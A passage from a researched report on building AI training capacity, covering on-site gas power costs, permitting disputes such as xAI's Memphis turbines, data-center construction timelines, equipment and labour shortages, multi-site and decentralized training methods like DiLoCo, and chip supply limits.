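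The calculation leaves out failures that affect every unit at once, such as an interruption in the gas supply. An isolated site also needs batteries or similar equipment to smooth its load, because thousands of synchronized chips can raise or cut their power draw within seconds, faster than a turbine can adjust its output.

### What does it add to the cost of the chips?

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a developer paying for its own gas plants with carbon capture would add about 20% to the cost of its chips. It assumed that an H100 costs $30,000 and needs 1.7 kW of site power. At about $2,500 per kW, the plant would cost about $4,000 per chip, and running it would cost another $2,000. Without carbon capture, the plant would cost only $900 per kW, and the added cost would fall to about 12%.

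Prices have risen a great deal since then. The chief executive of NextEra, a large US power company, said in 2025 that a combined-cycle plant that cost $785 per kW in 2022 would now cost $2,400. Adding the 20% increase that Mitsubishi reports for turbine contracts gives nearly $3,000, though that may be too high, since turbines are only part of a plant's cost. Nvidia's chief executive put the price of a Blackwell chip at $30,000–40,000. The table assumes $40,000 per chip, 2.5 kW of site power per chip, 25% spare capacity and four years of operation at Epoch AI's 4.5 cents per kWh.

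| Per chip | Epoch AI, 2024 (H100) | With 2026 prices (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Gas plant | $4,000 | $9,400 |
| Fuel and operation | $2,000 | $3,900 |
| Power as a share of chip cost | 20% | 33% |

At $30,000 per chip, the share would be 44%. Epoch AI expected its own figure to double to 40% by 2030 because the price per FLOP was falling faster than the energy per FLOP, so each dollar spent on chips would need more electricity. Power per dollar has risen more slowly than Epoch AI assumed, by only about 10% between the H100 and the GB200. At that pace, the 33% share would reach about 40% by 2030. At Epoch AI's faster pace, it would reach a little over 50%.

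A developer that can pay for the chips could afford even 50%, and these figures overstate the extra cost. Four years of grid electricity would cost about $7,600 per chip at the 8.7 cents per kWh that Epoch AI gives for data centers, so generating on site adds about $5,700, or 14% of the chip's price. The plant will also still have some value after four years. A $40,000 chip that loses its value evenly over four years loses $10,000 in an idle year, so a plant that brings the chips into use a year earlier roughly pays for itself.

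Epoch AI assumed that developers could keep adding power at about the price they were paying in 2024. Plant costs have tripled since 2022, which suggests that developers can't, and a rush to build tens of gigawatts would probably push the price up further.

### Pipelines, permits and neighbours

A 1 GW gas plant burns roughly 130–200 million cubic feet of gas a day, depending on its efficiency. A 5 GW campus would need between a third and half of the capacity of the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries gas from West Virginia to Virginia. Federal regulators approved the pipeline in 2017, and its owners planned to open it in 2018. Lawsuits over permits delayed it until Congress intervened in 2023, and it opened in June 2024 at more than twice the original cost estimate. Developers can avoid some of this delay and expense by building close to gas fields or existing pipelines.

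In the US, developers also need an air permit before they start building a large new source of pollution, and getting one for a major power plant usually takes years of consultation, according to Insider.gr's *Μισισιπής*. xAI tried to avoid this wait at its two Memphis data centers.

The Southern Environmental Law Center says xAI began running Colossus 1 in June 2024 with as many as 35 gas turbines without air permits. xAI removed the unpermitted units after the center gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, according to International Business Times Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*.

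For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI installed at least 27 between August and December 2025, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. At full output, they could power a 72-day training run of about 2.5e27 FLOP, five times the estimated compute for Grok 4. Installation took less than five months, while a new large turbine takes three years or more to arrive. Mississippi's environmental agency had accepted that the units were "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on trailers.

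In March 2026 the state issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines, and local groups have challenged it. The NAACP sued over the temporary turbines in April, and by July there were 59 of them. In August the company said it would replace them with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

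On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the lawsuit and ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) notes that the court has not tested the emissions alleged in the complaint, including about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Still, the ruling weakens the legal argument that allowed the Memphis build to go so fast, and gives other developers less reason to rely on it.

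Turbine makers play down the risk from local opposition. Siemens Energy's executives don't expect the US midterm elections to slow orders from data centers. However, Bruch questioned whether some installations make sense if they cause noise and pollution, according to dpa's *4,1 Milliarden* (2026). In Memphis, the court has not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction. If the judge grants it, Colossus 2 could lose much of its on-site power before the permanent plant is ready.

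## Why does a gigawatt campus take years to build?

A campus with its own turbines still needs land, buildings, transformers, cooling equipment and thousands of workers, and one late delivery can hold up everything else. Epoch AI puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years for the largest projects, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

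### From bare land to running chips

OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is among the best-documented gigawatt campuses. Lancium holds the land, Crusoe built the eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, and Oracle runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, but those for the gas plant permit and the building shells come from Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

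| Step | At Abilene | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the land | Before May 2024 | – |
| Land clearing | From May 2024 | Control of the land |
| Permit for a 360 MW gas plant | August 2024, approved in six days | A site and a plant design |
| Shells of buildings 1 and 2 | From September 2024 | Cleared ground |
| Substations | 200 MW on site since 2022; 1 GW more finished in 2026 | Transformers and power lines |
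| Electrical and cooling fit-out, building 1 | Until about September 2025 | A roof |
| Chip installation, building 1 | June to September 2025 | Power and cooling in that building |

Much of this work overlaps. Crews can pour foundations for one building while they fit out another, and the substation, the power plant and the chip order can all go ahead at the same time. Inside a single building, the sequence is mostly fixed. Once the roof is finished, Epoch AI allows 150 days for the interior work, the racks of chips and the network before the building starts operating.

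Building 1 took 16 months from land clearing to full operation. At that pace, eight buildings put up one after another would take more than ten years. By overlapping their construction, Crusoe reached an estimated 824 MW of IT power in 29 months. OpenAI didn't need the whole campus to start training. Building 1 holds about 127,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, that is enough for a run of about 6e26 FLOP in 72 days, slightly more compute than Grok 4 is estimated to have used.

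Abilene had an unusual advantage because an existing substation could supply its first two buildings, but the project still ran late. Crusoe had planned to finish all eight buildings by mid-2026, according to AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout*. Oracle revealed in April that only 200 MW was running, and Epoch AI then moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Problems with power and cooling equipment also shut the site down for days at a time in its first winter, according to reporting by The Information cited by Cleanview.

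### A fast site and a slow one

xAI filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. The company says others had told it the job would take 24 months. An average American house takes 234 days, as BOND, an investment firm, points out.

However, the factory already had walls and a roof. Epoch AI allows 150 days for the work after the roof is on, and xAI took about a month less. It saved the rest of the time by not putting up a building, and it ran gas turbines without air permits.

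Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* dates the land clearing for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to December 2024 and the first finished roofs to April 2026 at the latest. If the first halls opened 150 days after that, they would be operating by September 2026, but Epoch AI projects January 2028. That date comes from Meta, and Epoch AI assumes it coincides with the completion of three gas turbines. Some halls could open earlier, because Epoch AI thinks the turbines will serve only as backup and expects substations for a 1.8 GW load to be ready in December 2026.

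| Campus | Work began | IT power | Reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first phase | May 2024 | about 140 MW | September 2024 | 4 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 946 MW | August 2026 | 17 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 824 MW | November 2026 (estimate) | 29 months |
| Hyperion | December 2024 | 1,632 MW | January 2028 (projection) | 36 months |

The Colossus 2 dates come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. xAI again began beside an existing building. It had 200 MW ready in six months, compared with about 15 months for similar sites, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

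Abilene used on-site generation, but Amazon's New Carlisle campus grew faster on grid power. The two started at around the same time, and by Cleanview's count New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Most developers can't get a grid connection that quickly. The average wait for power in the US is four years, according to JLL figures that Lovely (2026) cites in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, while the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build.

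### Transformers and switchgear

Large transformers reduce the very high voltage of long-distance lines to a level a site can use. Switchgear, which includes circuit breakers, routes the power and cuts off faulty circuits. Electrical equipment accounts for less than 10% of a data center's cost, but one late item can stop the whole project, according to Antena 3's *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China*.

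Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (August 2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie survey in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery. The largest units, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144 weeks. According to Sightline Climate, a market research firm cited in Zhou's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*, delivery took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now take up to five years.

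These figures are hard to reconcile. An average of 128 weeks is about 29 months, which falls within Sightline's normal range from before 2020. Five years is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical order. But even the average wait is longer than it takes to construct the building, so developers have to order transformers before they break ground, and often before they have a customer.

Transformer makers expand their factories slowly because they build most large units to order. Workers wind the coils largely by hand, and each unit needs drying and high-voltage testing before it ships, so a new plant needs trained winders and a test hall. Like the turbine makers, transformer companies risk opening a factory just as the boom ends. Utilities compete for the same equipment because electric cars and electric heating are adding load to their grids.

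American buyers have turned to imports. The US bought more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. China's share is close to 30% in some categories of transformers and switchgear, so a trade dispute could lengthen the wait for this equipment.

### Electricians and other trades

Stargate's Abilene campus had roughly 6,400 workers in September 2025, according to *Inside Stargate AI's massive Texas data center campus* (2025). That is about 5,300 workers per gigawatt of the site's planned power, including cooling. Epoch AI's April 2026 review, *OpenAI Stargate*, lists five more campuses due in late 2028, with a combined 8.1 GW. At Abilene's ratio, they would need about 43,000 workers if all five reached peak staffing at the same time.

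Higher pay can draw electricians from other projects, but it increases the total number only slowly, since an American apprenticeship usually takes four to five years. Someone who starts in late 2026 will qualify around 2031. Crusoe completed its first two buildings by keeping thousands of people working around the clock.

Other companies move the work into factories. Giga, which sells prefabricated units with the power and cooling equipment already inside, claims that they cut the number of electricians on site from 400–500 to 30–40, though the factory needs electricians too. Meta has put some of its halls in tents. SynMax, which monitored 138 projects due in 2025, found that the construction method explained build times better than the company did. It left Meta's tents out of its typical figures, partly because they carry more operational risk.

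### Permits, pauses and elections

About a quarter of the planned US construction for AI is in Texas, according to CNN figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the state's data center projects. The same day, ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, suspended its first group study of large loads and stopped giving data centers of 75 MW or more approval to start drawing power. On 21 September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centers.

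Texas was issuing permits again by 16 November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the state's utility commission on 17 December.

The pause has held up far less construction than the size of the queue suggests. Developers had asked to connect more than 474 GW in Texas, where demand has never gone much above 90 GW. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 66 GW in its top tier and excluded 302 GW from the study.

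A longer freeze may follow. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the election on 3 November and takes office on 19 January, has promised to block all new data center approvals until the legislature passes protections on water, electricity and tax breaks. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) notes that the length of the freeze will depend on the legislature and on how far her legal powers reach. Projects that still lack a permit or a grid connection are most at risk. Texas has two unfinished Stargate campuses totaling 3.2 GW, and any approvals their later buildings still need could be delayed.

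Local opposition has slowed projects in other states:

- Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a small site, banned future data centers.
- New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline for Stargate's 2.2 GW campus there in March 2026.
- In Memphis, the city council postponed a vote on a 12-month moratorium for the second time in October, according to Baxtel's *xAI*.

These disputes are likely to continue. In an exit poll cited in CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*, 76% of voters nationwide opposed a new data center in their community.

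Developers also cancel projects for their own reasons. OpenAI dropped a 900 MW expansion at Abilene, but Microsoft took it over, so the capacity may still be built.

### How much of 2026's capacity is late?

Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the data center projects due in 2026 to be delayed, mainly by power constraints and shortages of grid equipment (Semafor, *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages*, 2026). It counted 140 projects totaling at least 16 GW due by the end of the year, with only about 5 GW under construction (Sims, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). The analysis firm Currence published the same totals and range in July (Patrizio, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, 2026), so the two estimates probably aren't independent.

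The range looks too low given Sightline's own numbers. If a data center takes 12 to 18 months to build and construction had not visibly started on 11 of the 16 GW, nearly 70% of the capacity should not be finished by the end of the year. Either Sightline overlooked some of the construction or more than half of the capacity will be late. For 2027, Sightline counts more than 25 GW planned and less than 10 GW under construction.

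These counts include many projects without firm financing or customers. Delays at the leading AI campuses are shorter. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 opened about two months late, and the last two opened about four or five months late. Microsoft's Fairwater campus may be delayed longer. In 2025, Epoch AI expected it to be complete by September 2027 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*), but it now expects completion in 2028.

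### Do larger clusters take longer?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that longer lead times would slow the growth of computing. It reasoned that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once because they don't know what it would earn. They will expand perhaps tenfold, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next step.

Each step up in scale also takes longer, because it depends on a slower process. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and a $10–30 billion campus with its own power plant takes two to three. At around $300 billion, the developer would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. The trend at the time implied that OpenAI would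 have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but accounting for longer lead times moved the projected date to about 2035.

Epoch AI meant this to apply to a company's total computing power. It expected the largest training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, as developers gave them a larger share of their chips. It also said the extra delay might be only four months per tenfold increase.

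The sites built since then fit the estimate of lead times fairly well. Abilene's first building took 16 months, and the full campus, with eight times the computing capacity, took 29. Colossus 2 has about 11 times the capacity that Colossus 1 had when it opened, and took 13 months longer. But Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion and was running in 17 months, well under the two to three years that Epoch AI expected for a slightly cheaper site. Hyperion is also ahead of the 2025 essay's forecast of late 2029 or 2030.

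The claim about investors has held up less well. By April 2026, when only two of Abilene's eight buildings were running, OpenAI's partners had work under way at six more sites. A developer that expects a three-year build can start three years ahead if someone will pay before the results are in. Epoch AI put OpenAI's computing at more than $15 billion in 2025, growing 2.2 times a year, which implies about $45 billion by November 2026. Abilene alone, at an estimated $31 billion including its buildings, was enough to keep OpenAI on that trend.

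A slowdown may still come with the next group of sites. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, expects no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when growth should return to the trend. No campus in Epoch AI's list of the largest planned sites comes close to 5 GW. Meta says Hyperion will eventually reach that size, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence at the Louisiana site that it will. Bye, in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, thought it highly unlikely that the US would have more than three 5 GW sites by 2030, and possible that it would have none.

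For a campus to be ready by mid-2030, a developer working at Hyperion's pace would have to clear the land by mid-2027, while one at Colossus 2's pace could wait until early 2029. At the average delivery time, either would need to order large transformers by early 2028. A developer facing the average four-year wait for grid power would have had to apply by mid-2026.

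## Can one run be spread over several sites?

A developer that can't get 5 GW at one site may be able to get 1 GW at each of five sites. OpenAI's seven Stargate sites, for example, are due to average about 1.3 GW. With current chips, one of those sites could support a 72-day run of about 6.5e27 FLOP, and all seven together could support about 4.5e28 FLOP if they can exchange data fast enough to train a single model.

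### Sharing a batch between sites

The simplest method is data parallelism. Every site holds a full copy of the model, processes part of each batch, and computes a gradient, the list of changes to make to the parameters. The sites combine their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. A site with twice the computing capacity processes twice as much of the batch, so all the sites finish at about the same time.

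Developers also divide the model itself among chips, by layer or within layers. Those chips have to exchange intermediate results many times per batch, compared with one exchange for data parallelism, so this method suits the short, fast links inside a site.

Distance slows that exchange a little. Signals travel through glass fiber at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 5 microseconds per kilometre. Microsoft's data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, so a signal between them takes at least 5.6 milliseconds (ms). Sending the gradients usually takes much longer:

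sending time = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth

At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B come to about 6.5 trillion bits. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) would take 11 minutes to send them, but Meta updated the model about every five seconds. To send them in a quarter of a second, two sites would need a link of 26 terabits per second (Tbps), the equivalent of 2,600 such connections. Developers can buy more bandwidth, though they can't shorten the signal delay much.

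### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* worked through a pre-training run on this principle. Epoch AI picked 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern US, each with roughly 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each one, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber.

Ten gigawatts would power about 3.7 million GB200 chips. At 30% utilization for 100 days, they would perform 5e28 FLOP, 100 times the estimated compute for Grok 4. Epoch AI assumed a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training this model would take the same total (6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion ≈ 5e28 FLOP).

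The design is feasible if the sites can combine their gradients in a small fraction of the time they spend on each batch:

1. **Time per batch.** Epoch AI estimated that a run of this size could use batches of 1.1 billion tokens before larger ones stopped helping much. The run would then take 1.8 million updates, and 100 days divided by 1.8 million is about 5 seconds.
2. **Sending time.** The gradients cover all 72 trillion parameters, or about 1.15 petabits at 16 bits each. A link of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) sends them in 190 ms.
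3. **Signal delay.** At 5 microseconds per kilometre, one trip around the ring takes 24 ms. Switches add about 28 microseconds at each site, which is negligible.

Exchanging gradients between sites takes about 215 ms, under Epoch AI's target of 250 ms, which is 5% of the time per batch. If the chips did nothing else during the exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. But the chips can start sending gradients for some layers while still computing others, so the delay should be smaller.

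To combine the gradients, the sites pass running totals around the ring in both directions. They split the gradients into 23 pieces so that every link stays in use. By the end of one trip, every site has the full sum, and each link has carried about one copy of the gradients in each direction.

The mixture-of-experts design makes it harder to spread the run over several sites. Computing time depends on the 4 trillion active parameters, but the sites have to send gradients for all 72 trillion. A dense model with 4 trillion parameters would take the same FLOP to train on the same text and need an eighteenth of the bandwidth.

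### What the network would cost

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI found that a network this fast would cost only $410 million. Laying 4,800 km of cable with about 120 pairs of fibers would cost $290 million, and switches for 23 sites would cost $120 million. Together that is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and the racks of chips would cost about $150 billion more.

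This estimate of the network's cost is probably too low. Epoch AI left out the amplifiers that boost the signal along each link, which it thought would add less than $5 million. Its budget also has no separate item for optical transceivers, which convert between electrical signals and light at each end of a link. A 6 Pbps link needs 7,500 channels of 800 Gbps, each with a transceiver at both ends, so 23 links need about 345,000 transceivers. At an illustrative $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, more than eight times as much as the rest of the network. The whole network would then cost about 4% as much as the buildings, and a developer spending $240 billion could still afford it.

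### Where the design could fail

The result depends heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated from much smaller experiments, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, each batch of the 10 GW run would take 0.27 seconds, and a 215 ms exchange would add almost 80% to the training time. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the signal delay alone would add 9%.

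Epoch AI chose these power plants to show that power is available in blocks of a few hundred megawatts, and doesn't expect the plants to supply data centers with their spare capacity. A real network would also need permits in many states, and each long link could fail. On the other hand, Epoch AI deliberately tested the hardest case. Part of a real run would go to reinforcement learning, whose rollouts are easier to spread across sites.

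Splitting a run also makes it easier to get power from the grid. Epoch AI notes that requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process, and that utilities worry about building lines for one huge customer who may go bankrupt. Using several smaller sites spreads that risk. If one region's grid is short of power on a hot afternoon, the site there can also handle a smaller part of each batch while the others handle more.

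Even so, Epoch AI expected developers to prefer single campuses, which are simpler to run and allow training methods that need constant communication. It predicted that they would link sites mainly for clusters above 10 GW. Companies have started building the links sooner. Microsoft announced a connection between its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites the following month, when no campus had yet reached 1 GW.

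### Exchanging updates less often

A developer can avoid most of the traffic by letting the sites train separately for a while. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Each site, called a learner, starts from the same parameters and trains alone on its own data for many steps, such as 100.
2. Each learner calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
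3. The learners average these changes and apply the average to the starting point, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds.
4. Every learner copies the result and begins the next round.

With 100 steps per round, the learners send about a hundredth as much data as they would with data parallelism. The original experiments used up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of learners, because their copies drift apart in more directions. Going from one learner to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If that trend continued, 10,000 learners would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same quality.

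DiLoCo still makes every learner wait for the slowest. Google DeepMind published a version without that wait in April 2026. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the model into 24 fragments and merge one fragment at each step, so each fragment comes round every 24 steps. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and handles the merging:

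1. The learners train continuously and report their progress to the syncer.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners to report, called a quorum. In most experiments the quorum was one.
3. The syncer then waits a little longer, for up to about one training step, so that slower learners can join.
4. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and merges their changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens.
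5. It sends the merged fragment to all the learners, which insert it into their copies while they keep training.

If a learner breaks down, the others carry on without it. When it returns after a long absence, it copies the current state from a healthy learner.

The short extra wait in step 3 has a large effect on model quality. The team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on two types of Google chip that run at different speeds. When every learner had to wait for the rest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time, and the model averaged 37.6 on vision benchmarks. With a quorum of one and no extra wait, the chips were never idle, but the score fell to 25.7. Adding the wait raised the score to 37.0, and the chips were still never idle.

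### How well does Decoupled DiLoCo work?

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) simulates training a model with 5 billion parameters across eight data centers and finds that its method needs 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for data parallelism. The lower figure relies on compressing the updates from 16 bits to 4, which slightly reduced vision scores in one test. Without compression, the method needs 3.3 Gbps, a 60-fold saving. If that saving held for Epoch AI's 10 GW run, each link would need about 100 Tbps, or two pairs of fibers instead of the 120 in the original design.

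Model quality was about the same as with data parallelism. A model with 9 billion parameters averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on vision benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 with data parallelism. A small model's quality fell slightly with 16 learners, and Epoch AI's design has more sites than any of the tests had learners.

These models are small by frontier standards. The largest quality test trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3e22 FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. Decoupled DiLoCo's results improved relative to data parallelism as training got longer, which is encouraging, but nobody has published a comparison near 1e26 FLOP.

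The method also keeps more chips working when hardware fails. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year and calculated the share of time spent on useful training:

| Simulated chips | One learner | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% |

The single learner in the table uses data parallelism, dropping failed chips and continuing with the rest. Douillard's summary compares 88% with 27% at 1.2 million chips, but the 27% is for a system that can't drop failed chips, so the single learner's 58% is the fairer comparison.

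The real experiments used thousands of chips, with the batch reduced to imitate failures in a larger cluster. The assumed failure rate is also harsh. Meta's Llama 3.1 run had about one interruption per chip every five years. At that rate, a cluster of 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as a simulated one of 480,000. The table suggests useful time of about 73% with one learner and 95% with eight, a gain of about 1.3 times, compared with 2 times in the simulation.

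Google has also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2–5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because it reserved no extra bandwidth for the conventional run, whereas a developer would do so for a large run. Sending a full set of this model's gradients takes 38 seconds at 5 Gbps, so data parallelism was bound to be slow.

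### What companies have built

Google has trained models across several buildings for years. Its first Gemini model used multiple data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though Google hasn't disclosed how many or how far apart they were. Epoch AI thinks Gemini 2.5 ran in two to four nearby buildings that drew between 20 and 200 MW in total. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) list Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as further examples and point to a group of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska about 100 km apart. A signal takes half a millisecond to travel that far.

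Microsoft is trying to train models across much longer distances. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network between the company's two Fairwater sites, built partly from new fiber and partly from cables it already owned. Microsoft spread the work over distant sites because that is where it could find land and power. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) likewise says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of one facility. The Wisconsin site began running in 2026 and is connected to the one in Atlanta, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*. Microsoft's announcements name no model trained across both sites.

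Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the network for a 1 GW cluster that occupies several buildings in one region. The same equipment can connect each pair of regions at 16–48 Pbps, about three to eight times the bandwidth in Epoch AI's 10 GW design. At those speeds, sending the gradients of a model with 72 trillion parameters would take 24–72 ms. Meta doesn't give the distance between the regions.

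Smaller companies have begun to sell the same approach. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, says it joined two clusters 52 miles apart into one, using a link with 111 Tbps of bandwidth and a delay of 0.9 ms. The delay is plausible, since a signal needs 0.84 ms for the round trip. The bandwidth is far below 6 Pbps but slightly above the 100 Tbps that the 10 GW run might need with Decoupled DiLoCo. DriveNets is advertising its own product, and its claim to the first commercial deployment seems to conflict with what Google and Microsoft had already built.

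Long-distance fiber is growing too. Zayo, a US network operator, is adding more than 8,000 miles, almost three times the length of Epoch AI's ring, with Nvidia as an early customer (Casper, 2026, *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*). Google introduced its Virgo network in 2026 to treat a whole campus as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect distant clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

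Training across neighbouring buildings is established practice. Companies have built links between sites hundreds of kilometres apart, and in 2025 Nvidia tested a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Only calculations so far support a frontier pre-training run over thousands of kilometres, although they leave a fair amount of room for error.

### Training over the internet

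Some developers want to train models on computers that belong to many different owners, connected by the ordinary internet. Bandwidth is a much bigger problem for this kind of training. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 at that speed with plain data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo and compression make it possible to spread a small run over several sites. Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens, exchanging updates every 100 steps and compressing them to 8 bits. Its computers trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. Epoch AI thinks that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large, and so a run about 64 times as large under the compute-optimal rule.

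By the end of 2025, the largest pre-training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP. The upper figure is roughly a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Covenant AI has since published a model with 72 billion parameters. Training it by the compute-optimal rule would have taken about 6e23 FLOP.

These runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown fivefold. If both trends continued, internet-based training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last, because the developers would have to persuade enough people to contribute their chips. It used two earlier networks as a guide:

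| Network | Size | Possible training run |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins | 2.4e18 FLOP/s at its peak | 2e25 FLOP in 100 days |
| Bitcoin | about $30 billion of equipment | 3e27 FLOP |

Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Even a network the size of Bitcoin's would support less than a fiftieth of the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI considers feasible for the largest run by 2030. Companies that can afford their own data centers also have little reason to accept slow connections and lower quality.

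### Can regulators still find large runs?

Some proposals for regulating AI rely on governments knowing who has enough chips to train a frontier model. Spreading a run over several sites does little to hide the chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers capable of such a run, and governments could track their chip purchases. Each site would still be large, and laying fiber between the sites would be hard to conceal.

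A customer that rents chips could split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size. Kryś and colleagues argue that this makes it more important for cloud companies to check who their customers are. Reinforcement learning could also make runs harder to monitor, since it needs less communication between sites and so fewer visible cables. Rules that apply only to large data centers would miss internet-based runs, and a network as large as Folding@home at its peak could train a model with about as much compute as GPT-4 used.

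## How many AI chips can be made by 2030?

Each gigawatt of site power can run about 400,000 GB200s, so a developer that secures 5 GW, at one site or several, needs about two million. A few companies control the supply. TSMC, in Taiwan, has most of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors and almost all the capacity for joining them to their memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

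### From wafer to finished chip

TSMC makes processor dies from logic wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines add or remove material along the pattern. TSMC repeats this many times to build layers of circuits, then cuts the wafer into dies. Names such as 5 nm and 3 nm refer to successive generations of the process, each of which fits more circuits into the same area.

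Meanwhile, memory makers stack dies of DRAM, computers' ordinary working memory, into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The last main step is advanced packaging, in which TSMC places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before.

A chip needs all three supplies, so total output is the smallest of these numbers:

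- logic wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip
- memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- packaging wafers × working chips per packaging wafer

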